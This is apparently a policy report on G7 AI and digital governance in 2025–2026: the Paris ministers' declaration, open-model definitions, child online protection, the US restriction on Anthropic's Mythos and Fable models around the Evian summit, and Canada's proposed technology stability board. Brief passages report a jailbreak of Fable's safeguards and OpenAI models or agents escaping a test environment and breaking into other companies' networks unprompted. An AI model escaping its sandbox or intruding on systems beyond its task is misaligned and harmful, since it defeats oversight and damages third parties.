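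The writing tool Rytr could generate detailed customer reviews from very little information. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive shoppers and barred it from offering a review generator. The FTC withdrew the order in December 2025, under new leadership that believed a tool with lawful uses should not be illegal merely because some customers might misuse it. That limit on liability is defensible, but it is narrower than the approach of European privacy authorities, which expect developers to assess likely harms before release.

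Tensions over foreign rules also grew. In August 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned large American technology companies that they might break US law if they weakened Americans' privacy or security to satisfy European or British requirements.

American authorities are still willing to act on price coordination and the protection of children. Under the new administration, the Justice Department pursued its case against RealPage to a settlement, and in September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. American authorities have moved furthest from the other G7 members on whether developers should be held responsible for what other people might do with their products.

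## France's 2026 priorities and the Paris digital ministers' declaration

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, almost a year before its G7 presidency began. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration. France brought several of the summit's themes into its G7 year, and on 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of all seven members adopted a joint declaration in Paris. France gave up most of what it wanted on the environment to secure that agreement.

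### The Paris AI Action Summit

The summit was the third in a series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a meeting about severe risks. France and India, the co-hosts, gave much more attention to investment, jobs and the environment. Just before the summit opened, President Emmanuel Macron announced that private investors would put €109 billion into AI in France in the coming years. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that he called this France's equivalent of Stargate, the huge American data-centre project.

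The summit declaration, which China signed, called for "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and recorded the first discussion of AI's energy use at one of these summits. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. The Americans had also reportedly objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive AI" (The Independent, *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*).

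Britain gave almost the opposite reason. Its government agreed with much of the text but thought it had too little practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. Sustainability was probably not the problem, since Britain signed a separate summit text on it.

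France kept the environmental theme of the 2025 AI Action Summit for its G7 presidency. At the summit, it had helped launch the Coalition for Sustainable AI, in which governments, companies and researchers look for ways to reduce AI's environmental damage and use AI to address ecological problems. Unlike the summit declaration, however, a G7 declaration could not go ahead unless the United States signed it.

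### Four months of negotiation

The French economy minister presented the priorities of the G7's finance and digital tracks on 3 February 2026. Officials then held four rounds of talks, the last of which ended two days before the ministers met. *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), a French government press pack, sets out this calendar and France's goals. At the meeting, the ministers had 70 minutes for each of the four priorities and ten minutes to adopt the declaration, so they could have changed very little of it.

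Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, represented the United States. On 27 May, French officials told reporters that the Americans would not commit to tackling the technology industry's environmental impact and did not want to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*).

Japan presented its guideline on how government offices should buy and use generative AI and hoped the other members would treat it as a model, according to its Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026). This may explain why the declaration recommends purchasing guidelines that private companies can also consult.

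### Secure AI

In the G7 declaration, the ministers recognised that AI systems and models "may be misused by malicious actors", citing "malicious cyber activities" and "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities" as examples. The leaders had left such risks out of their AI texts at Apulia and Kananaskis.

The list is still shorter than the one in the Hiroshima code, which also covers nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. The ministers did not mention loss of human control. France had also wanted the list to include explosives. France argued that governments must identify and name these risks before they can deal with them together, and by that standard it got most of what it wanted.

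France did less well on what to do about the risks. It had hoped for strong common language on AI safety as a "global common good", and wanted the protections in the EU's AI Act to spread beyond Europe so that no company could gain from looser rules elsewhere. Neither is in the declaration, where the ministers chose a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks.

The Paris declaration uses the word "safety" only in its passages on minors. The labour ministers' 2024 plan was about "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but the Paris ministers wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy". Translation may explain part of this, because the French word *sûre* can mean either safe or secure. The UK government's summary, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), still lists the subject as "AI safety". The Paris wording also suits the US and British governments, which both removed "safety"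 from the names of their national AI institutes in 2025.

The ministers commended the revised Reporting Framework and announced one new initiative on risk, a series of talks about risk assessment frameworks. These frameworks are the rules an organisation uses to decide how dangerous a model is. The talks would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of government AI safety institutes.

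To see why comparison is difficult, suppose two developers test whether their models could help someone make a dangerous virus. The first asks beginners to plan the work, half using the model and half using only a search engine, and compares the plans. The second has its model answer 200 virology exam questions. Both developers report a "moderate" risk. A government cannot tell from this which model is more dangerous, because the tests measure different things and each company defined "moderate" for itself.

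If the talks established which tests and risk levels roughly correspond, governments could compare the two models, and developers might not have to repeat similar tests for every country. But the ministers set no deadline, promised no common thresholds and did not agree to share their test results. They also wanted the talks to promote innovation and adoption.

The ministers also planned further expert talks on detecting AI-generated content. These could help France improve its "meta-detector", an open-source tool that runs several detectors on the same item and compares their results. Two French government bodies built it: PEReN, which analyses digital platforms, and Viginum, which monitors foreign interference online. PEReN keeps its code for detecting generated text in a folder named after the AI Action Summit (PEReN's *generated-text-detection*), which suggests that this work also began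 at the summit.

Combining detectors can reduce false alarms. Suppose three detectors each wrongly flag 5 percent of genuine photographs. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will flag only about one genuine photograph in 8,000. If they share a weakness, such as mistaking heavy compression for a sign of AI, the figure could be close to one in 20. Requiring all three to agree also lets more fakes through. Contributions from other countries would help most if they added detectors that work in different ways.

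### Degrees of AI openness

Companies often describe a model as "open" when they have published its weights but not the data or code they used to train it. The G7 (2026) *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, a non-binding text adopted with the declaration, asks them to specify what they have released. It also warns against "open washing", or making a model sound more open than it is.

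The Vision has four principles: communities of developers and users shape what openness means; openness is a matter of degree; an AI model has several parts, each of which can be open or closed; and labels should accurately describe which parts are available. The scale has four degrees. The examples in the table do not come from the G7.

| Degree | What the developer releases free of charge | Licence | Example |
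|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, the code to run the model, the training code and all the training data | Open source | OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description of any data it cannot share for legal or technical reasons | Open source | A hospital's model trained on confidential patient records (hypothetical) |
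| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run the model | Open source | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run the model | Restricts use | Meta's Llama 4 |

Llama 4 is "Weights Available" on this scale, although people often call Llama models open source, and AI Productivity's *G7 Nations Agree on Shared Definitions for Open-Source AI and Open Weights* calls them "open weights". The model belongs on the scale because anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the weights and the code to run it for free. Meta has not released the full training data, which rules out the top degree, or the training code, which rules out the second. The third requires a licence that lets people use, study, change and share the model without restriction, but Meta's licence bans certain uses, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and withholds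 rights to the model from companies based in the EU.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, helped draft the Vision over three months and took part in the negotiations. The G7's standard for "Open Source AI" is stricter than the initiative's own, because developers may withhold training data only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible (Open Source Initiative (2026)). The French government thought the text could become the first internationally recognised definition of an open-source AI model.

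The distinction between "Open Weights AI" and "Weights Available AI" would be useful to a public agency choosing a model. The agency could run the first kind on its own computers and adapt it for any purpose. For the second, a lawyer would first have to read the licence. Analysts at RedMonk also accept that AI needs degrees of openness, although ordinary software code is either open source or not.

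The scale gives too much weight to the licence. A university that published its model's weights, code and complete training data but prohibited commercial use would be in the lowest degree, alongside companies that publish only the weights and the code to run them, although researchers would learn far more from the university's model. The fourth principle, under which the university should also list everything it has released, partly corrects this.

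More importantly, the degrees do not depend on what a model can do. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. This matters far more for a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon than for one that translates recipes. The ministers acknowledged such risks in the Vision but left them to "future work". France also had a commercial reason to emphasise the benefits, as Mistral AI, its leading developer, has released many of its models with open weights.

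### A five-minute test for small firms

The ministers' other product on AI adoption was the SME AI Readiness Tool, a free online questionnaire. The OECD's *Is your business AI-ready?* (2026) has six sections covering the firm, its digital equipment and staff, the AI tools it uses, how widely it uses them, its readiness to manage them, and the obstacles it faces. The questionnaire takes about five minutes, and the answers stay in the user's browser.

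The coffee roaster from the Canadian Blueprint could learn more from this tool than from the Blueprint. It would show her which of the four OECD profiles fits her business, how similar firms use AI, and which of her country's government programmes, such as training grants or loan guarantees, match her needs. It would not show whether the forecasting software she is considering is worth its price.

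The tool is also only in English, a serious limitation for small firms in countries such as Italy and Japan. The OECD labelled it a pilot version and warned that G7 governments had given its content only a preliminary check by May 2026, so it might be incomplete or wrong. The UK government's announcement, *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, presented the tool as a way for small firms to adopt AI "at pace".

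### How sustainability became resource efficiency

France conceded the most on its third priority, which its officials had called "the resilience and sustainability of the digital sector". The press pack's timetable for 29 May still lists a session on *durabilité* (sustainability), but the declaration's heading is "Ensuring Resilience and Resource Efficiency of the Digital Sector".

The French government had said it was concerned because it expected digital technology's share of world greenhouse gas emissions to rise from about 4 percent to 7 percent by 2040. It attributed about 80 percent of the industry's environmental footprint to making equipment, so a policy that covered only the electricity used by data centres would miss most of the damage.

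| What France wanted | What the ministers adopted |
|---|---|
| Shared methods for measuring environmental impact | Voluntary sharing of knowledge and good practice, including on measurement |
| Attention to water, metals, electronic waste and pollution as well as energy | Energy and "natural resources", with none of the four named |
| Longer-lasting devices and more efficient AI models | More efficient models and hardware, but nothing on how long devices last |
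| Compatible standards and rules, to spare companies conflicting duties | No commitment on environmental standards or rules |

The declaration does not mention climate change, carbon or emissions, though the ministers did call for "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable" energy. "Durable" is an odd word for energy in English, but in French it normally means "sustainable", and Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* translates it that way in its English edition. The word may be a compromise that each side could interpret as it liked.

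Parts of the declaration suit the American position better than that of France, which had asked for the industry to use less electricity. The ministers said they were "committed to powering AI now and in the future" and wanted diversified energy generation and modern grids. They expected AI to put growing pressure on grids "at current energy production levels", which implies that the answer is to produce more electricity.

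Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, said she would have liked to go further. She told reporters it would be "highly ambitious" to expect precise action from the United States, CP24 reported. But she called it a huge step that the Americans now recognised the need to discuss the subject, which they had not when the talks began.

At Kananaskis a year earlier, Trump's government had already joined the other members in recognising AI's pressure on grids, and the energy ministers' work plan of October 2025 had already made measurement voluntary. France mainly added the reference to natural resources and to "negative externalities", costs that an industry imposes on other people.

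France also published, on its own authority, the *Illustrative list of G7 governmental and private actors’ existing practices* (G7 French Presidency, 2026), which covers 32 practices. Some have legal force. For example, France offers data centres a lower electricity tax only if they meet efficiency conditions. Another entry, listed for Italy, Japan and the EU, combines mandatory reporting with an efficiency threshold for new data centres, under which cooling and other equipment may use no more than 30 units of electricity for every 100 that the computers use.

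The list could help an official drafting similar rules, but it also reflects the disagreement fairly accurately. France appears in 21 of the 32 entries, alone or with others. The American entries come from universities, Nvidia and Salesforce, not from the US government.

The retreat extended beyond AI. In *Le G7 a produit des résultats, tout en montrant ses limites*, an article for the French research institute IDDRI, Kauffmann and Barchiche (2026) write that the G7 dropped its earlier references to climate, sustainable development and equity to reach consensus in 2026. They argue that the G7 can still make progress on some environmental problems under other names, such as the security of mineral supplies. This argument only partly applies to AI. More efficient models save electricity whatever reason governments give for wanting them, but governments may overlook the water that data centres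 use and the waste from old equipment if nobody measures them.

France was seeking investment in data centres, not trying to limit them. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank had committed up to €75 billion to French data centres with a capacity of 5 gigawatts. Macron was advertising the country's plentiful nuclear power. A common measure of emissions would probably have made France more attractive to investors, so its environmental and commercial aims fitted together well.

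### Children, platforms and chatbots

The fourth priority produced the broadest agreement. In the G7 (2026) principles on minors, adopted the same day, the ministers supported:

1. effective checks on users' ages that also protect privacy;
2. protective default settings, and recommendation systems that do not maximise children's attention;
3. action against child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones;
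4. parental controls that are easy to use;
5. education in digital skills and AI;
6. assessment and reduction of risks by digital services;
7. cooperation between companies, governments, researchers and families, including the sharing of data.

The first principle is weaker than France wanted. The French press pack described age checks that exclude "self-declaration", in which a child types in a date of birth. France had good evidence against this method, since 67 percent of French children aged 8 to 10 said they had a social media account even though most services set a minimum age of 13. The ministers asked for "robust" and "reliable" checks but did not rule out self-declaration. They also wanted checks to be "risk-based" and to use the least invasive means, so a company could argue that a date of birth is enough for a service it considers low-risk.

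The ministers called on companies to put the principles into action and accepted that each jurisdiction might apply them in its own way. This is weaker than Le Hénanff's claim that the agreement would leave platforms "no choice but to change their way of working". Platforms in France have less choice because the EU's Digital Services Act was already binding before the Paris meeting. In *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online*, UNICEF welcomed the agreement but asked for an implementation plan with clear timelines and accountability.

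On 17 June, at Evian, the leaders issued a call to protect minors, which they defined as everyone under 18 (Prime Minister's Office (2026)). Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported it. The call is softer than the ministers' text on recommendation systems. The ministers had written that these systems should not maximise minors' attention, whereas the leaders noted that such features "have raised concerns".

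The leaders went further than the ministers on chatbots. The ministers had mentioned chatbots as a source of risk, including "manipulative simulated interactions", but had not named them in any of the seven principles. The leaders recognised that conversational AI could harm children's well-being and safety, and said it was "important" for providers to introduce default safety settings, parental controls and age checks "in a timely manner".

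A 14-year-old who opened an account with a companion chatbot would then start with the safer settings, which her parents could adjust. The leaders did not say what those settings should prevent. A provider could block sexual content and still let the chatbot tell her that it misses her when she logs off. Such a message is closer to the manipulation the G7's privacy authorities had warned about in 2024. The leaders were much firmer about child sexual abuse material, which they said companies "must" detect and remove.

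They also asked the digital ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026. They set no measure of progress, such as the share of chatbots with working age checks, and did not ask companies to report their changes.

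## The Evian summit and access to American frontier models

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian, the United States restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's two newest models. The company responded by switching both off worldwide. At the summit, leaders and AI executives discussed giving "trusted partners" access to such models and creating a forum of democracies to set common standards, but the leaders put neither idea into the texts they adopted. The US government withdrew the restrictions on 30 June but kept the power to impose them again.

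### Mythos and the order of 12 June

Anthropic's Mythos model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. It could help a bank repair weaknesses in its own systems or help a criminal break in. In April 2026, Anthropic therefore released the model only to selected organisations. By June these included health, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

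The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos marked a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Kirton wrote in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) that Mythos had shocked all the G7 leaders by showing how vulnerable their governments, companies and infrastructure were.

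On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse for hacking. The US government had helped test it and approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon then warned officials that it had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", the safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials the bypass was narrow. The administration says the company failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

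On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before supplying Mythos or Fable to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

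Anthropic and the US government described the danger differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

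Both accounts could be true. A minor demonstration does not show how much a determined intelligence service could get out of the model, and Anthropic thought someone would probably bypass all the safeguards eventually.

### The letter and the executive order

The Commerce Department imposed the June restriction by letter, not, as Kirton writes, through an executive order signed by President Trump. It was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on foreign military intelligence.

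Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

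Lutnick's licence requirement did not formally contradict the executive order, because he used a different legal power and the order left agencies' existing powers intact. It was still a sharp change of policy, because a company that read the order on 2 June had good reason to think it could release a model without the government's permission.

Lutnick's legal basis was also doubtful. Fable users send questions over the internet and receive answers, but not the model itself. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had advised companies that such remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to the whole world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

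The department could argue that access lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers to huge numbers of questions. This is a real problem, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of it. But the export rules already exempt ordinary finished software, which a skilled engineer can also take apart and partly copy.

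On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and asked whether he had consulted other agencies as the law required. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the department's export-control bureau told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

### The working lunch of 17 June

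The leaders met the AI executives for about 110 minutes on the summit's last day. Kirton counts it as the second formal session between G7 leaders and company heads at a summit, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

Twelve companies took part, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). The American companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Salesforce. The others were Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan), Synthesia (Britain) and an Indian developer. Trump brought Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The leaders of invited countries, including Egypt and South Korea, also attended.

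Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the first executive to speak. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). He wanted an international forum to set accepted standards for testing models, impartially analyze their capabilities and risks, and help governments cooperate.

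Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States would lead the work and that common standards could help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models" (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). The connection is plausible, because if an allied country tested and protected models as strictly as the United States did, Washington would have less reason to treat that country's citizens as a special risk. Common standards would also suit OpenAI, which sells its models abroad and could suddenly lose those customers if it received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

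Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, an OpenAI official told Semafor. The board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, brings together financial authorities and writes standards that its members apply through their own laws. It cannot force them to, but unlike the G7 it has a permanent staff to follow up. It also includes China, whereas the AI forum would be for democracies. The leaders and executives largely agreed on keeping China at bay, according to five people in the room cited in *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

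Macron made the bluntest case for access. Newsday (2026) reported that he said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He argued that sharing Mythos was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could disappear at any moment. France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

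Von der Leyen, speaking for the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and pointed out that European and American banks depend on one another's systems, so a weakness in one could harm the other. "We test planes before flying them," she said, according to Payne and Brice. Aviation is a good model for what she wanted, since European and American regulators accept much of each other's safety certification under a binding agreement, though they had no comparable agreement on AI.

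Most public information about Altman's proposal comes from his own company. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, confirmed that there was support for working together, but said only, "I think the consensus was we need something." Brookings (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the results were enforceable. The second condition is harder for the G7 to meet because it cannot enforce its own commitments.

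### The trusted partners scheme

On the summit's first evening, diplomats had begun to discuss an exemption for allies, mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The exemption would have let a limited number of partner countries or companies use the models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The diplomats gave no criteria for choosing partners and did not say whether the United States could later withdraw their access.

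The name has caused some confusion because American officials also used it for a domestic arrangement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. These were approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could also use the model, but allied governments and companies gained no access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

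He dropped the licence requirement for both models four days later, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security problems, according to DW.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected organisations | The general public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved American organisations | No customers |
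| 30 June | Anthropic may again supply selected organisations abroad | Anthropic may again supply the public abroad |
| 1 July | No change | The general public, worldwide |

A Canadian power company using Mythos 5 to check the software that controls its grid, for example, would have lost access to the model on 12 June, and the exemption of 26 June would not have helped. From 30 June, Anthropic could have restored the company's access without a licence. The trusted partners scheme could have kept the company connected throughout if Washington had approved the company or Canada as a partner.

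No published agreement appears to have established the scheme by December 2026. Lifting the restrictions removed the most urgent reason for an agreement, but foreign users still had no guarantee of access. The Commerce Department can restrict it again when it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). On 3 August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) were still asking the administration how it would avoid cutting off allied users who posed no security risk.

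In practice, allies have had to negotiate with the companies. In early July the European Commission already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic had planned to add 150 organisations to Glasswing, but the expansion depends on the company's choices as well as the US government's permission.

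The government can also influence a release without an export order. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI initially released its newest model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners.

### What the leaders put in writing

The leaders adopted nine texts at Evian, none of them about AI as a whole. Their only agreement on frontier models is a paragraph containing three requests in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

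| Who is to act | What the leaders want |
|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central bank governors, together with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies | To "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including in finance, while considering productivity and jobs |
| The G7 cyber expert group, which works on the security of the financial system | To share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate" |
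| Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups | To continue their dialogue, which the leaders only "encourage" |

News reports described the first request as an assessment or study, but the leaders asked only for discussion, with no report or deadline. The request to the cyber experts is more useful, because a bank that learns how an AI-assisted attack worked elsewhere can prepare for it. But the phrase "as appropriate" lets the experts decide how much to share.

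The paragraph does not mention access to models, common tests, biological weapons or loss of human control, and it assigns no work to the digital ministers. The leaders called on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities. Elsewhere in the statement, they said they wanted to reduce "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies and to prevent technology from leaking abroad. Canadian officials could read the first aim as support for domestic AI, and American officials could read the second as support for export controls, although that passage is mainly about unfair trade practices.

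Macron described a much larger agreement. He said the members were building a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies that would set common standards for frontier models and share information on security (Macron 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he added. Ministers were to complete the work in September.

His account fits what Lehane and Gomez said about the lunch, so he probably did not invent the support for a platform. But he was reporting a conversation, and none of the other leaders had signed a commitment to a platform. The autumn follow-up produced only a chair's statement, and a press conference is even weaker evidence of a G7 commitment than that.

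Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, wrote that the leaders had unanimously agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The quotation is misleading because the phrase comes from the G7 leaders' call to protect minors online, where the stated purpose is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders wrote only that research "benefits from" such evaluations and that they would support them, and did not agree to test whether a model could attack a bank or help someone make a weapon.

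### Sovereignty and security

The other members had worried for years about relying on American technology, and the June order gave them a concrete example. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that they were "quite annoyed and upset" by the unequal treatment. Carney was more diplomatic, saying on his way to Evian that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

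Canada and the EU had already published plans to do so. On 3 June the European Commission proposed measures to support European chips and cloud services and to use more open-source technology. Canada followed a day later with a $2.3 billion strategy that includes a national supercomputer (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). Canada had also formed a technology alliance with Germany, and Cohere had announced it would buy the German developer Aleph Alpha (Scott, 2026, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*).

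A domestic supplier protects a country against a sudden order from the US government, but public money spent on computing is not available for other purposes, and users may have to accept a weaker model. A weaker model matters most in cybersecurity, where a hospital that checks its software with the second-best model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with the best one. A domestic model is also not fully independent if it runs on American chips. For the next few years, therefore, the other G7 members need reliable access to American models as well as alternatives to them.

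Unpredictability also harms the United States, whose government wants other countries to build on American chips, cloud services and models. The June order gave them a reason not to. The five senators warned that foreign customers might turn to cheap Chinese models instead. Many of these have open weights, so a company that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. The senators also noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though investors may have had other reasons for buying.

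The American security case is nevertheless serious. Frontier models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with very little human help, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. A government that learns of a possible bypass in a model this capable may have to act before it knows how bad the problem is. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted the legal basis of the June letter but thought the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis.

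The order was much broader than this concern required. Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The letter barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using Mythos without a licence, but did not restrict an American citizen secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Two weeks later the department accepted that it could safely exempt American organisations it had checked, along with their foreign staff. It could have offered the same exemption to power companies and hospitals in allied countries, which is roughly what the diplomats had asked Lutnick for at Evian.

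## Attempts to coordinate on frontier model risks after Evian

Macron had said at Evian that ministers would finish the plan for cooperation on frontier models in September, but they missed that date. Canada proposed an international "technology stability board" that month, and the digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss frontier risks, but by early December neither effort had produced a new institution. The most detailed commitments of the autumn, in the Paris Call of 9 November, came from outside the G7, and only two G7 countries were among the first to sign it.

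### Canada's technology stability board

In mid-September Carney suggested an AI safety body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, a comparison he had already made at Evian. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts that day, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Solomon had also called a meeting of G20 ministers about safety the previous Friday. The board would evaluate models before release and check that they were "aligned", meaning that they did what they were supposed to do.

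Public alarm about AI had grown over the summer. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and the heads of some of the biggest AI companies had said development should slow down. Solomon told reporters that fears of models "slipping out of control" were real but not new, and that the speed of progress had changed.

Canada and Germany were also among 20 countries that issued a statement at the UN General Assembly that day, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). These governments wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability. But when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to its proposed rules on chatbots and its $150 million for the Canadian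 researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

Solomon's public descriptions of the board do not specify who would belong to it, who would pay for it or what would happen to a model that failed its tests. He called the board urgent on 3 December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its computer systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. However, he did not directly answer when asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

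### What an AI board could copy from finance

The FSB grew out of a smaller forum that the G7's finance ministers and central bankers set up in 1999. The G20 enlarged it ten years later. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, along with organisations such as the International Monetary Fund. Its charter creates no legal obligations.

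Much of the FSB's influence comes from peer review. Officials from several members examine how another member supervises its financial system, or how all members have carried out a particular reform, and the FSB publishes the findings. A government can ignore the recommendations, but then has to explain itself to countries whose banks do business with its own.

An AI board could copy this fairly cheaply. For example, British and Japanese experts could examine how Canada's AI Safety Institute tests models and publish any weaknesses they find. The board could also start with a few governments and grow, as the FSB did.

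The FSB's way of measuring risk would be much harder to copy for AI. Each year it names about 30 banks whose failure could do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators require them to hold extra capital to absorb losses. A bank in the lowest group with €500 billion in risk-weighted assets needs an extra 1 percent, or €5 billion, and regulators can check whether it has that capital. AI has no comparable unit for the danger that a model will escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. A board would have little to compare as long as two developers can both report a "moderate" risk after completely different tests.

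Bank supervisors also had legal powers to inspect banks' records long before the FSB existed, whereas national AI institutes mostly test models with the developers' permission. Peer review can reveal that a regulator is neglecting its powers, but it cannot give legal powers to an institute that lacks them.

The comparison with the FSB is weakest for the task Solomon emphasised, testing models before release. The FSB does not inspect banks itself, whereas a board that tested models would need its own specialists, access to unreleased models and very good protection against theft. Leaving the testing to national institutes and having the board compare their methods and results would be more practical and closer to how the FSB works.

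Financial standards can take years to reach national law. Banking regulators agreed the final part of their post-crisis capital rules in 2017, and Britain planned to apply it from January 2027. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an AI board would have to revise its standards much faster.

Finally, Canada would have to decide whether its board should include China, as the FSB does. Leaving China out would make it easier to exchange confidential test results, but the board would then have no say over Chinese developers, whose open-weight models people can download almost anywhere.

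The board would need American cooperation even more. Under the Commerce Department's June letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let British government testers use Mythos. If Washington imposed such a restriction again, the board could lose access to the models it most needed to examine.

### The chair's statement of 20 October

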